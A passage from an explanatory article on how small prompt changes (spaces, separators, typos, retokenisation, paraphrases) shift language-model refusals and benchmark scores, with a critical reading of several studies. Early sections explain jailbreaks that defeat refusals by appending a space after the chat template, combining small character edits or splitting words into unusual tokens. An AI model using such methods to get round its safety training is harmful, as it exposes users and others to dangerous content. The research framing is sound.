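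Part of the effect may come from the position where the model predicts its first word. The template's reply marker carries a clear signal of harmfulness, and *Any-Depth Alignment* found a much weaker one at a generic token such as a newline. Adding a space after the template makes the model predict from a generic token, where the signal may also be weaker. Lin and colleagues did not measure activations, so this remains a guess.

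The models that resisted the attack provide the best evidence that training matters. Vicuna and Guanaco use the same tokenizer as Llama-2, so the tokenizer alone cannot explain why Llama-2 resisted and they did not. Llama-2 began every reply with a space by default, which suggests that its fine-tuning had included replies that follow a lone space. Lin and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 examples, adding a space before each example for one copy. The attack then succeeded on 23% of requests to the copy trained with the added spaces and 99% of requests to the other copy.

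The added training protected Vicuna mainly against the space, and other punctuation still worked. When the researchers tried a large set of single-character tokens on Llama-2, a few letters from non-Latin alphabets raised its rate to more than 30%.

### Why a one-token search missed the space

Lin and colleagues also used GCG to look for the most effective single token on Vicuna-7B. They first had to modify the published code, which could not select a space. The search kept switching between tokens over 100 steps, so they tested the five it had chosen most often. Their success rates ranged from 12% to 81%, compared with 100% for the space.

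GCG's target was probably the main problem. GCG looks for a token that makes "Sure, here is" more likely, but the added space makes a numbered list more likely. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose a visitor asks the museum chatbot for a packing list and the search compares two tokens.

| Added token | "I" (an apology) | "Sure" | "1" (a list) | Loss on "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
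| Space | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 4.61 |
| Other token | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.00 |

GCG would choose the other token because its loss is lower, even though the chatbot would almost certainly still apologise. With the space, the chatbot would probably write the packing list.

A gradient also helps little when there is only one position to fill, because trying every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 32,000 evaluations per request, an eighth of the number in a standard GCG run. Trying single-character tokens directly found many that succeeded on 99% or 100% of requests to Vicuna-7B, so GCG had missed much better tokens than the ones it chose.

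### When one token can change the prediction

These models are transformers, in which the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. Appending a space therefore leaves the earlier activations unchanged. It adds one new position at the end, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from that position.

Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved when a few changed tokens cannot matter much. Take two prompts $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each $n$ tokens long, and let $d(\alpha,\beta)$ be the share of positions at which they differ. Let $T(\alpha)$ be the model's next-token probabilities after $\alpha$. For every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a threshold $\delta > 0$ such that

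$$\alpha_n=\beta_n \ \text{ and } \ d(\alpha,\beta)\le\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lVert T(\alpha)-T(\beta)\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The threshold depends on the model and the tolerance but not on the length of the prompt. The theorem covers models whose representation of token positions stays within fixed bounds, including the most common designs.

The proof rests on the fact that attention computes a weighted average. At the last position, the average is

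$$a_n=\frac{w_1v_1+\dots+w_nv_n}{w_1+\dots+w_n}$$

where $v_i$ is the information from token $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. In a given layer, all weights lie between two positive constants $c$ and $C$, so one token's share of the average is at most $C/(cn)$. If $C$ is ten times $c$, a single token contributes at most 1% of the average in a prompt of 1,000 tokens. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the same bound is 50%. The full proof also has to show that these small differences stay small from one layer to the next.

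The last token is an exception because the layer uses it directly, as well as through the average. The theorem therefore applies only if the last token stays the same, and appending a space changes it. The space can then change the prediction a great deal, but it doesn't have to, and Llama-2 kept refusing. The theorem also may not rule out a large change from an edit within a short request, since one changed token may already exceed the threshold.

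Pasten and colleagues asked several models to continue a row of 190 zeros. They changed some of the zeros to ones but always left the last zero alone. Changing a single zero never altered the predicted next token in 100 trials per model. When they changed more zeros, changes near the end altered the prediction most often, those in the middle less often, and those near the start hardly ever. This is consistent with the position test on Vicuna, where only a space at the very end had an effect.

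This stability is a weakness when a single token should change the answer. In another experiment, the researchers asked models whether a Python function was free of syntax errors, then introduced an error by changing one token. Llama-3-8B changed its answer for 21% of the functions, and phi-4 never did.

### Small edits to requests on newer models

Users can't edit the template, but they can misspell their own message. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, tried about 520,000 single-letter substitutions in 50 harmful requests on four open models, including Qwen-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured refusal with the logit gap at the first token of the reply:

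$$\text{gap} = \max_{r \in R} z_r - \max_{a \in A} z_a$$

Here $z$ is a token's logit, $R$ is a set of refusal openings such as "I" and "Sorry", and $A$ is a set of compliant ones such as "Sure" and "Here". A positive gap means the most likely refusal opening is more probable than the most likely compliant one.

Every substitution changed the token sequence, but only 13% to 25%, depending on the model, moved the gap by more than 1. The sensitive positions were mostly in the words that made the request harmful. A shift of 1 is usually too small to cause an answer, because the average gap on unedited requests was between 9 and 16 in the three chat models for which the paper reports it. At a gap of 9, the refusal opening is about 8,100 times as likely as the compliant one, and at 8 it is about 3,000 times as likely. A single typo will therefore rarely undo a refusal in these models.

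Several edits together can turn a refusal into an answer. Li and colleagues used a search to combine small edits, which made the gap negative for 80% to 100% of the refused requests on each of five models. Another language model rated 48% of the 167 resulting replies that they examined as at least partly harmful. In the rest, the tested model refused later in the reply or gave nothing harmful.

The proposed explanation is that the edits break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. The model can often still work out the meaning because pretraining includes plenty of messy text, but safety training uses clean text. A scan of 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets found no deliberately fragmented requests, though the developers' own training data may differ. Reasoning before answering seemed to help. With it, the attack success rate against Qwen-3-4B fell from 5.5% to 1.5%, a difference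 of only eight out of 200 requests.

The same text can also be split into different tokens. A tokenizer may normally encode "rain" as one token, but "ra" and "in" spell the same word. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses "non-canonical" for any split other than the tokenizer's own, and finds that models handle such splits better in some languages than in others. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models cope surprisingly well with them. This ability can be a problem for refusals. In *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025), replies to a harmful request tended to become more harmful as the split moved further from the standard one. Users of hosted chatbots normally send text, which the provider splits, so this attack requires more direct access to the model.

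*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removed the start and end markers, the role labels and finally the whole prompt template. The format could strongly affect how much safety a model lost, but no single part of the template explained the whole loss.

Most evidence on commercial models comes from edits larger than a single character. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took about 65 requests that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused and reworded each one 25 times. GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the rewordings and GPT-4o refused 95.6%, but 31.8% of the original requests to GPT-4.1 and 27.7% of those to GPT-4o had at least one rewording that the model did not fully refuse. If every rewording had the same independent 5.3% chance of success on GPT-4.1, about 74% of the requests would have had at least one success, so the failures were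 concentrated in a minority of requests. Some rewordings asked for less detail or only a general description, so part of the apparent instability may be a reasonable response to a milder request.

Refusal rates appear steadier in some newer models. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that process images and text, small changes to the input moved GPT-4.1's refusal rate by more than 25 percentage points, but the average change for the GPT-5 and Gemini families was below 5 points. The benchmark focuses on unnecessary refusals, so its results are only indirect evidence of how reliably these models refuse harmful requests.

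## How one character changes accuracy on ordinary tasks

Prompts for ordinary tasks often begin with a few worked examples, each a question with its answer, to show what kind of reply the user wants. Whoever writes the prompt has to choose how to separate the examples. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols as separators. They used one separator at a time and kept the rest of the prompt the same. With a hash sign, the end of one example and the start of the next might read "Answer: B#Which planet is the largest?".

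They ran the test on four open chat models and on GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI. The main benchmark was MMLU, a large set of four-option questions on subjects from history to mathematics. The open models also answered ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The table gives MMLU accuracy with the best and worst separators, and the gap between best and worst on each benchmark, in percentage points.

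| Model | Best on MMLU | Worst on MMLU | Spread, MMLU | Spread, ARC | Spread, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (newline) | 33.7% (ampersand) | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (exclamation mark) | 41.5% (hash) | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (exclamation mark) | 30.8% (question mark) | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (exclamation mark) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
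| GPT-4o | 78.6% (at sign) | 33.0% (question mark) | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

The published spread for Qwen on MMLU is slightly too small. The paper's full results include a score of 40.05% with the dollar sign, which makes the spread 25.0 points.

Differences this large can change which model scores highest. With a newline, Gemma scored 54.0%, Qwen 52.5% and Llama-3.1-8B 52.0%. With an exclamation mark, Qwen scored 65.0%, Gemma 60.2% and Llama 48.0%. Su and colleagues claim that an evaluator can put any model first by changing only the separator. For Llama-3.1-8B, their full MMLU results support this only if the evaluator may use a different separator for each model. For example, Llama's score with a newline is higher than Qwen's with a hash sign and Gemma's with a question mark. When all three small models use the same separator, Qwen comes first with 25 of the 30 separators, Gemma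 with five and Llama with none.

Gemma would lead on ARC-Challenge even if the models were tested with different separators, because its worst score of 59.2% is higher than the best score of either of the other two. A ranking is most likely to be misleading when developers each report results from their own prompt format.

Using a larger model did not remove the sensitivity. Llama-3.1-70B scored higher on average than Llama-3.1-8B on all three benchmarks, but its spread was only slightly smaller on MMLU and was much larger on CommonsenseQA. Adding more worked examples did not remove the sensitivity either. On a task that sorts bank customers' messages into categories, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy could be 20% or 80%, depending on whether a space or a newline separated the examples.

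### Lost ability or a missed answer

A low score may mean that the model chose the wrong answer, or that it would have given the right one in a form the scoring method didn't recognize. Su and colleagues scored the open models by taking whichever of the possible answers had the highest probability. This meant that no answer could be marked wrong because of its wording, but the result can still be misleading if the model is unlikely to begin its reply with an answer letter. Suppose the first token of the reply is "The" with a probability of 0.95, "C" with 0.012 and "B" with 0.010. The software records C, although the model might have gone on to write "The answer is B".

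OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities Su and colleagues needed for GPT-4o, so they had the model write a reply and extracted the answer with a text pattern. The standard pattern did not extract answers correctly, so they wrote their own. It accepts a letter from A to D only at the start of the reply or directly after a word such as "answer" or "choice", so "It must be B" would count as wrong even if B were correct. They do not report how many replies their pattern failed to match.

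Two of the 30 separators account for most of GPT-4o's 45.6-point spread. It scored 33.0% with a question mark, 48.9% with a colon, and between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28. Without those two, the spread is 17.6 points, similar to that of the open models. If GPT-4o had still answered 78.6% of questions correctly with the question mark, the answer-matching pattern would have had to miss 58% of the correct answers to produce a score of 33.0%. We can't tell whether this happened without reading the replies, so the 45.6-point spread is weak evidence that the model lost ability.

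### Naming the separator

As a simple remedy, Su and colleagues added a line to the open models' prompts naming the character that separated the examples, which helps show how much ability remained. They left out Gemma, which has no system prompt. The table compares results with and without the line, averaged over the 30 separators.

| Model | Benchmark | Average without | Average with | Spread without | Spread with |
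|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 39.8% | 42.7% | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 49.7% | 63.9% | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU | 73.7% | 76.5% | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 29.9% | 57.8% | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 81.7% | 83.1% | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | CommonsenseQA | 52.2% | 77.8% | 40.0 | 17.9 |

Adding a line with no information about the answers raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on CommonsenseQA by 25.6 points. Much of its low average therefore came from how it processed the prompt rather than from missing knowledge.

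Naming the separator raises average accuracy more consistently than it narrows the spread between separators, although Su and colleagues say it makes models more robust. The spread hardly changed for Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU. It grew for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, because accuracy rose a lot with most separators but only from 24.2% to 28.0% with the underscore.

The paper also recommends the newline and the exclamation mark, which worked well for the open models. GPT-4o scored below its average of 69.3% with both, so the advice may not apply to other models or scoring methods.

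Another experiment in the same paper suggests that models need not be this sensitive. Su and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.2-3B on a public instruction dataset, one with the usual newline in the chat template and the other with randomly varied characters in its place. They present varying the characters as a failed remedy because it brought no consistent improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. But the choice of separator barely affected either copy's accuracy on MMLU, which varied by about 1 point for the ordinary copy and 2 points for the other. The ordinary copy's worst score, 57.0%, was higher than the best score of the larger Llama-3.1-8B in the main test. The paper gives no results for Llama-3.2-3B before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning removed the sensitivity or the model never had it.

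### Does the separator redirect attention?

Su and colleagues looked for the cause in a lookup task, where the prompt lists keys with their values and the model has to return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator. The researchers then removed parts of the input and measured how much the output changed. The correct key's influence relative to the other keys was 25% greater with a newline than with a space, a difference far too large to be chance.

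The paper concludes that a good separator steers the model's attention to the relevant example. The measurement is consistent with this but does not establish the cause, because any model that answers correctly has to depend on the correct key, whatever made it succeed. The paper calls the results attention scores, but they come from removing inputs and measuring the effect on the output, which may not match the attention weights inside the network. The test also covers only one model and two separators.

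### Typing errors

Choosing a different separator changes the prompt everywhere the separator appears, which is five times in a prompt with five examples. Typing errors also usually change many characters, and they damage words in the question itself, so studies of them do not measure the effect of one wrong character.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a chosen share of the words in each question, either replacing one character in the word with a neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent characters. Accuracy fell most on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. The table gives the average accuracy of four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

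| Words with an error | Neighbouring key | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 5% | 61.9% | 54.9% |
| 10% | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| 20% | 38.2% | 23.3% |
| 30% | 19.1% | 11.2% |

At the 5% rate, a 40-word problem contains two errors. If both reduce accuracy equally, one neighbouring-key error reduces it by about 3 points and one swap by about 7. This is a rough estimate, because Zhu and colleagues did not test single errors. Adding fillers such as "um" lengthened the prompt but hardly affected accuracy.

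Some of the errors changed the problem itself. If a swap turns 48 into 84, the correct answer changes, but the evaluation still expects the old one. Zhu and colleagues found that, on problems they had solved before the swaps, the models failed 77% of the time when an error affected a numeral and 33% of the time otherwise. Changed numbers therefore inflate the measured loss of accuracy but do not explain all of it.

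The size of the effect also varied between experiments in the same paper. Swapping characters in 10% of the words reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8% to 42.0% in the main test. In a separate test on 500 problems, with the same model and error rate, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference, so details like the prompt template or the particular errors probably matter a lot.

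Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to misspelt words breaking into unfamiliar tokens. The number of tokens alone cannot explain it, because Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on 100 problems fell from 95% to 79% with swapped characters, but only to 91% with errors typical of scanned text, which broke the words into even more tokens. The researchers suggest that the model had seen the tokens from scanning errors before.

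They also tested the role of attention more directly than Su and colleagues had. While a model processed a misspelt problem, they gave it the attention pattern from the correct version. This significantly reduced accuracy in three of the four open models. When they also restored the embeddings of the correct tokens, three models regained 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy. The correct attention pattern seems to help only if the model also has the correct embeddings.

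### Typing errors and reasoning

Zhu and colleagues found that typing errors reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy more when the model reasoned before answering. They could turn reasoning on and off in this OpenAI model. Its average accuracy on correctly spelt questions was almost the same in both modes, 0.908 with reasoning off and 0.905 with it on. Neighbouring-key errors in 10% of the words reduced accuracy by 0.093 with reasoning off and by 0.147 with it on. The table breaks down these losses by benchmark.

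| Benchmark | Loss, reasoning off | Loss, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.093 | 0.147 |

The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the damage, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best, because each benchmark contributed only 100 questions. Most of the extra loss comes from HellaSwag, and on PIQA the loss was smaller with reasoning on. The difference between the average losses is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the results as independent samples. Swapped characters also produced a larger average loss with reasoning on (0.087) than with it off (0.050). The results are better evidence that reasoning failed to repair the errors than that it made them worse.

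Repairing the text first was not reliable either. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B lost to neighbouring-key errors on BoolQ, but it made the results worse for swapped characters. When the model rewrote the questions itself, its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73% to 13% because it also changed the passages it needed to answer from.

### Other languages and legal questions

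Realistic typing errors that don't change numbers seem to lower scores less. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models on errors generated from the keyboard layouts of 12 languages, leaving numbers unchanged whether written as digits or as words. With errors in 10% of the words, the chat versions lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their original score, depending on the model's family and size. A fall from 50% to 47.5%, for example, counts as a 5% loss.

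The losses differed between languages. Qwen models lost 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali, while Gemma models improved slightly in English and lost 11.9% in Russian. The kind of error also mattered. With errors in 70% of the words, a Gemma model with 4 billion weights solved 38.8% of mathematics problems when the errors followed the keyboard layout and 12.0% when they did not.

In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal benchmarks overstate how useful models are to people without a lawyer. The questions come from experts who have already selected and ordered the relevant facts. People who represent themselves may make typing errors, but they may also omit an important fact or bury it in a long story. Lou and Shin report that three models did worse on a sample of law exam questions after two kinds of degradation. Their argument is about messy accounts in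 general, and a model that handles misspelt words perfectly could still fail when a fact is missing.

### The same text in different tokens

A typing error changes both the text and its tokens. An experimenter can change only the tokens by splitting the same text in a non-canonical way, as in the earlier tests on refusals. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared this retokenisation with typing errors. They made many altered copies of each problem and had OLMo-2 7B answer each copy once, always picking the most probable token. They also gave it the unaltered problem many times, sampling each reply at random.

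For each method they calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a problem succeed, this chance is

$$\text{pass}(k) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$. With two successes in ten attempts, the chance is 20% for one attempt and 53% for three.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, random sampling from the unaltered prompt did best for every number of attempts. Prompts with typing errors came next, and retokenised prompts did worst, even though retokenisation left every character unchanged.

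That ranking does not mean that splitting a word into unusual tokens is worse than misspelling it. Jain and colleagues varied the rate of both changes, but a typing error altered one character in a token, while retokenisation could break the token into many pieces. In the programming problems, they also added typing errors only to the written description, not to the surrounding code. A fair comparison of single edits would need to match the number of changed tokens.

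In another test, Jain and colleagues showed the model a passage in unusual tokens, followed by the same passage in its normal tokens. The earlier copy reduced the average log loss on the normal version from about 2.5 to about 0.06 per token, which corresponds to a rise in the typical token probability from 0.08 to 0.94. The model could therefore recover the text almost perfectly, yet it solved fewer programming problems when they came in unusual tokens. The size of this drop varied by model. Qwen3-8B did nearly as well with retokenised problems as with random sampling from the normal prompt, while the Gemma and Pythia models did considerably worse.

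## Scoring a model by its worst prompt

When answers are graded right or wrong, worst-prompt performance counts a question as correct only if the model answers every wording of it correctly, whereas pass(k) requires only one success in several attempts.

### Two definitions of the worst score

Let $s_{q,p}$ be a model's score on query $q$ with wording $p$. For $m$ queries, worst-prompt performance takes the lowest score for each query and then averages:

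$$W_{\text{query}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{q} \min_{p}\, s_{q,p}$$

Many studies work with prompt templates, which put the same instructions and formatting around every question. They average each template's scores over all the questions and then take the lowest average:

$$W_{\text{template}} = \min_{p}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{q} s_{q,p}$$

The two scores can differ by the full range of the scale. Suppose a test has two questions and two templates, and the model solves only the first question with one template and only the second with the other.

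| | Template A | Template B | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Question 2 | wrong | right | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Both templates score 50%, so the worst-template score is 50% and the spread between templates is zero. The worst-prompt score is 0%, because the model fails each question under one of the templates. Taking the highest score for each question gives 100%.

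The worst-prompt score can never exceed the worst-template score. On every question, the lowest score is at most the score under the worst template, and averaging over the questions preserves this. For the same reason, the spread between template averages can never exceed the average spread within questions. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, calculates how much of the spread within questions a comparison of templates misses:

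$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{spread between template averages}}{\text{average spread within questions}}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 100%. Sadrieh found an average $\rho$ of 54% across four models and 11 datasets. The lowest figure was 15%, on a sentence-completion test where a few templates did badly on nearly every question.

An operator who puts every request into one fixed template can choose a template that works well, so template averages are the relevant measure in that case. The worst-prompt score suits services whose users choose the wording.

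### RobustAlpacaEval

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, proposed the worst-prompt score as a lower bound on what users can expect. Their benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, starts from a small set of varied user requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each, and people checked and revised them so that they kept the meaning and read naturally. Each request has its own paraphrases, so there are no shared templates to average over. (Sadrieh cites the study as an example of scoring by template, which is a mistake.)

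The requests are open-ended, so there is no answer key. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's reply with a reply of its own and estimates the probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means the two models are equally good.

| Model | Original wording | Worst | Best | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 16.3 | 4.4 | 36.6 | 15.3 | 11.8 |
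| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5 | 5.4 | 39.9 | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 | 4.2 | 45.3 | 21.8 | 14.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.6 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 19.5 | 13.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.5 | 4.8 | 52.1 | 24.0 | 16.3 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 8.7 | 62.4 | 31.0 | 19.1 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 29.2 | 15.6 |

Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 32.2% on the original wordings, 9.4% at worst and 54.9% at best. The best score counts only the most successful of eleven replies to each request, so it does not mean that the model matched GPT-4 Turbo.

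Comparing models only on the original wording can also be misleading. Llama-2-70B-chat scored higher than Gemma-1.1-7B on the original wording, but Gemma had the higher average over all eleven wordings.

Whether larger models are more robust depends on the measure. Cao and colleagues conclude that they are not, because the standard deviation across wordings rose from 13.3 for the smallest Llama model to 15.6 for the largest. But a model that nearly always loses has little room to vary. As a share of the average score, the standard deviation fell from 68% to 53% between the same two models, and the worst score rose from 5.4 to 9.4.

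### Predicting the worst wording

Cao and colleagues found almost no wordings that were bad for every model, so an evaluator generally can't find bad wordings once and warn users of every model about them. All three Llama models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and both Gemma models for 13%. With eleven wordings, chance alone would produce about 1% and 9%.

They also compared how the models ranked all eleven wordings, using Kendall's $W$, which measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.44 for the Llama models, 0.55 for the Gemma models and 0.24 for all seven models, which they interpret as moderate agreement within a family and weak agreement overall. But unrelated rankings from $n$ models give an average $W$ of $1/n$, so two models average 0.5 by chance. The equivalent average correlation between pairs of models is roughly 0.16 for Llama, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.11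 for all seven. Models from the same family therefore agreed hardly more than models from different families.

Access to the model did not help much either. Earlier work had suggested that prompts with low perplexity, meaning text to which the model assigns high probability, get better results. On RobustAlpacaEval, low perplexity went with better replies for some requests and worse replies for about as many others. Cao and colleagues then trained a small network to predict which of two wordings would do better from the model's hidden states (its internal activations). Its accuracy was close to 50%, about the same as guessing. Models asked which of two wordings would help them more were right 50% to 53% of the time. When the choice was between the best and worst wordings, Llama-2-70B-chat picked correctly 59% of the time.

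The results do not distinguish between two explanations. Each model may have its own quirks, too irregular for these methods to detect, or the lowest score may be partly bad luck, which no feature of the prompt could predict.

### What voting achieved

Since the bad wordings could not be avoided in advance, Cao and colleagues tried combining all eleven. To produce a single reply, the model computes its next-token probabilities after every wording and chooses each token from the average. Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate with this method was 31.4%, compared with a worst score of 9.4% without averaging.

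Much of that gain follows from the definition, because voting leaves only one reply, which makes the worst, best and average scores identical. The old average is therefore a fairer baseline. Compared with it, voting raised the score by 2.2 points for the 70B model and 2.8 for the 7B model, but lowered it by 6.7 for the 13B model. Voting protects a user from an unlucky phrasing, but it requires generating paraphrases and doing several times as much computation.

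Two other remedies failed. When the Llama models rewrote the requests into wording that suited them, their average scores fell by 10 to 14 points. Training them to give consistent answers across paraphrases slightly reduced the variation but also lowered the averages.

### The number of wordings and the role of chance

Adding more wordings can lower a model's worst score but cannot raise it. Cao and colleagues calculated Llama-2-70B-chat's scores for every possible subset of the eleven wordings, then averaged the results for subsets of each size.

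| Wordings | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 42.0 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| 8 | 11.2 | 52.2 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

They consider ten paraphrases enough because the curve flattens, but the eleventh wording still lowered the score by about half a point. A worst-prompt score therefore means little without the number of wordings tried, and two scores are comparable only if that number is the same.

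Chance alone also creates a gap between the worst and best scores. Suppose a model answers every question correctly 90% of the time, independently on each of eleven wordings, and the wording makes no difference. The probability that it gets a question right all eleven times is

$$0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$$

Its worst-prompt score would be about 31% and its best-prompt score almost exactly 100%. An evaluator who saw only these two numbers might call the model extremely sensitive to phrasing.

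Repeated sampling, or running each phrasing several times, separates random failures from failures caused by the phrasing. Suppose two museum chatbots each get ten phrasings of a question about Sunday opening hours. The first answers wrongly one time in ten, whatever the phrasing. The second always fails on one phrasing and never on the others. If the evaluator runs each phrasing once, both chatbots average one failure in ten. With 20 runs per phrasing, the first chatbot fails about twice on each, while the second fails all 20 times on one and never on the rest.

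In general, let $\pi_{q,p}$ be the probability that the model answers query $q$ correctly with wording $p$, and let $\bar{\pi}_q$ be its average over the wordings. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result $Y$ has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_q(\bar{\pi}_q)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(\pi_{q,p})\big]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{q,p}(1-\pi_{q,p})\big]}_{\text{noise}}$$

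The wording term is 0 and the noise term is 0.09 for the first chatbot, and the reverse is true for the second. A single run per wording gives only the sum of the two terms.

Even with 20 runs per phrasing, the first chatbot's measured success rates would differ slightly between phrasings by chance, with a variance of about 0.09/20, or 0.0045. The evaluator has to subtract this from the observed variance before attributing the rest to wording. The lowest measured rate is also likely to be too low, because picking the minimum favours phrasings that scored low by chance. One remedy is to choose the worst phrasing from one batch of runs and score it on a fresh batch. A simpler check is to measure one phrasing's success rate as many times as there are phrasings and compare the lowest result with the ordinary worst-prompt score.

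If the software always picks the most probable token, differences between wordings are repeatable, although a judge may still add noise of its own.

### Searching through formats

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept a prompt's words the same and varied only its format. Their tool, FormatSpread, generates plausible formats from rules that can change the punctuation after a label such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, capitalization and the numbering of options. It then searches for the formats with the highest and lowest accuracy on a task and reports the difference, or spread. Because the spread compares average accuracies, it can miss changes in individual answers that cancel out, as in the two-question example.

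Running every format on every question would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy. To find the best format, it draws one value from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats therefore get more tests than poor ones. Half the tests go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. Like GCG, FormatSpread searches for prompts that change a model's behaviour, but it needs no gradients and considers only formats that a person might plausibly write.

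With ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The spread remained considerable with larger models, instruction tuning and more worked examples.

Chance could explain some of the median spread but not the largest spreads. If a model guessed at random between two answers, testing ten formats on 1,000 questions each would still produce an average spread of about 5 points.

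Format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, switching to a different format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

### Evaluating with many instructions

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of task instructions such as "Write a word that does not contain the letter". They collected about 5,000 paraphrases and tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using 6.5 million test items in total. On 15 of 25 tasks, they found two paraphrases that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models.

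Very small edits sometimes had large effects. One instruction asked GPT-3.5 to say which of two words was longer. Putting the words in quotation marks raised its accuracy from 4% to 70%.

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on its purpose. A developer who will build one fixed template into a product should compare models by their best template. A company announcing a new model should report the average over templates. For a platform with many uses, they propose a combined score:

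$$\text{combined} = \text{best} \times \big(1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\big)$$

On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct had a best score of 0.74 and an average of 0.17. Its combined score is the best score multiplied by one minus the gap between the two, which is 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. A steadier model with a best score of 0.50 and an average of 0.45 would get 0.48.

None of these summaries includes the lowest score, but the highest score, like the lowest, depends partly on chance. Each template ran on only 100 randomly chosen items. If 240 templates all had a true accuracy of 50%, the highest score would still be about 64%. For this reason, Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to test the highest-scoring template on new items.

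### Brittlebench

Most of these models are now several generations old. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on altered versions of existing benchmarks. They made four kinds of change: errors within and between words (such as typos and extra spaces), padding around the prompt, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. According to a model judge, 99.8% of the changes it checked kept all the information needed to answer.

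The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each kind to the original prompt. The figures are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

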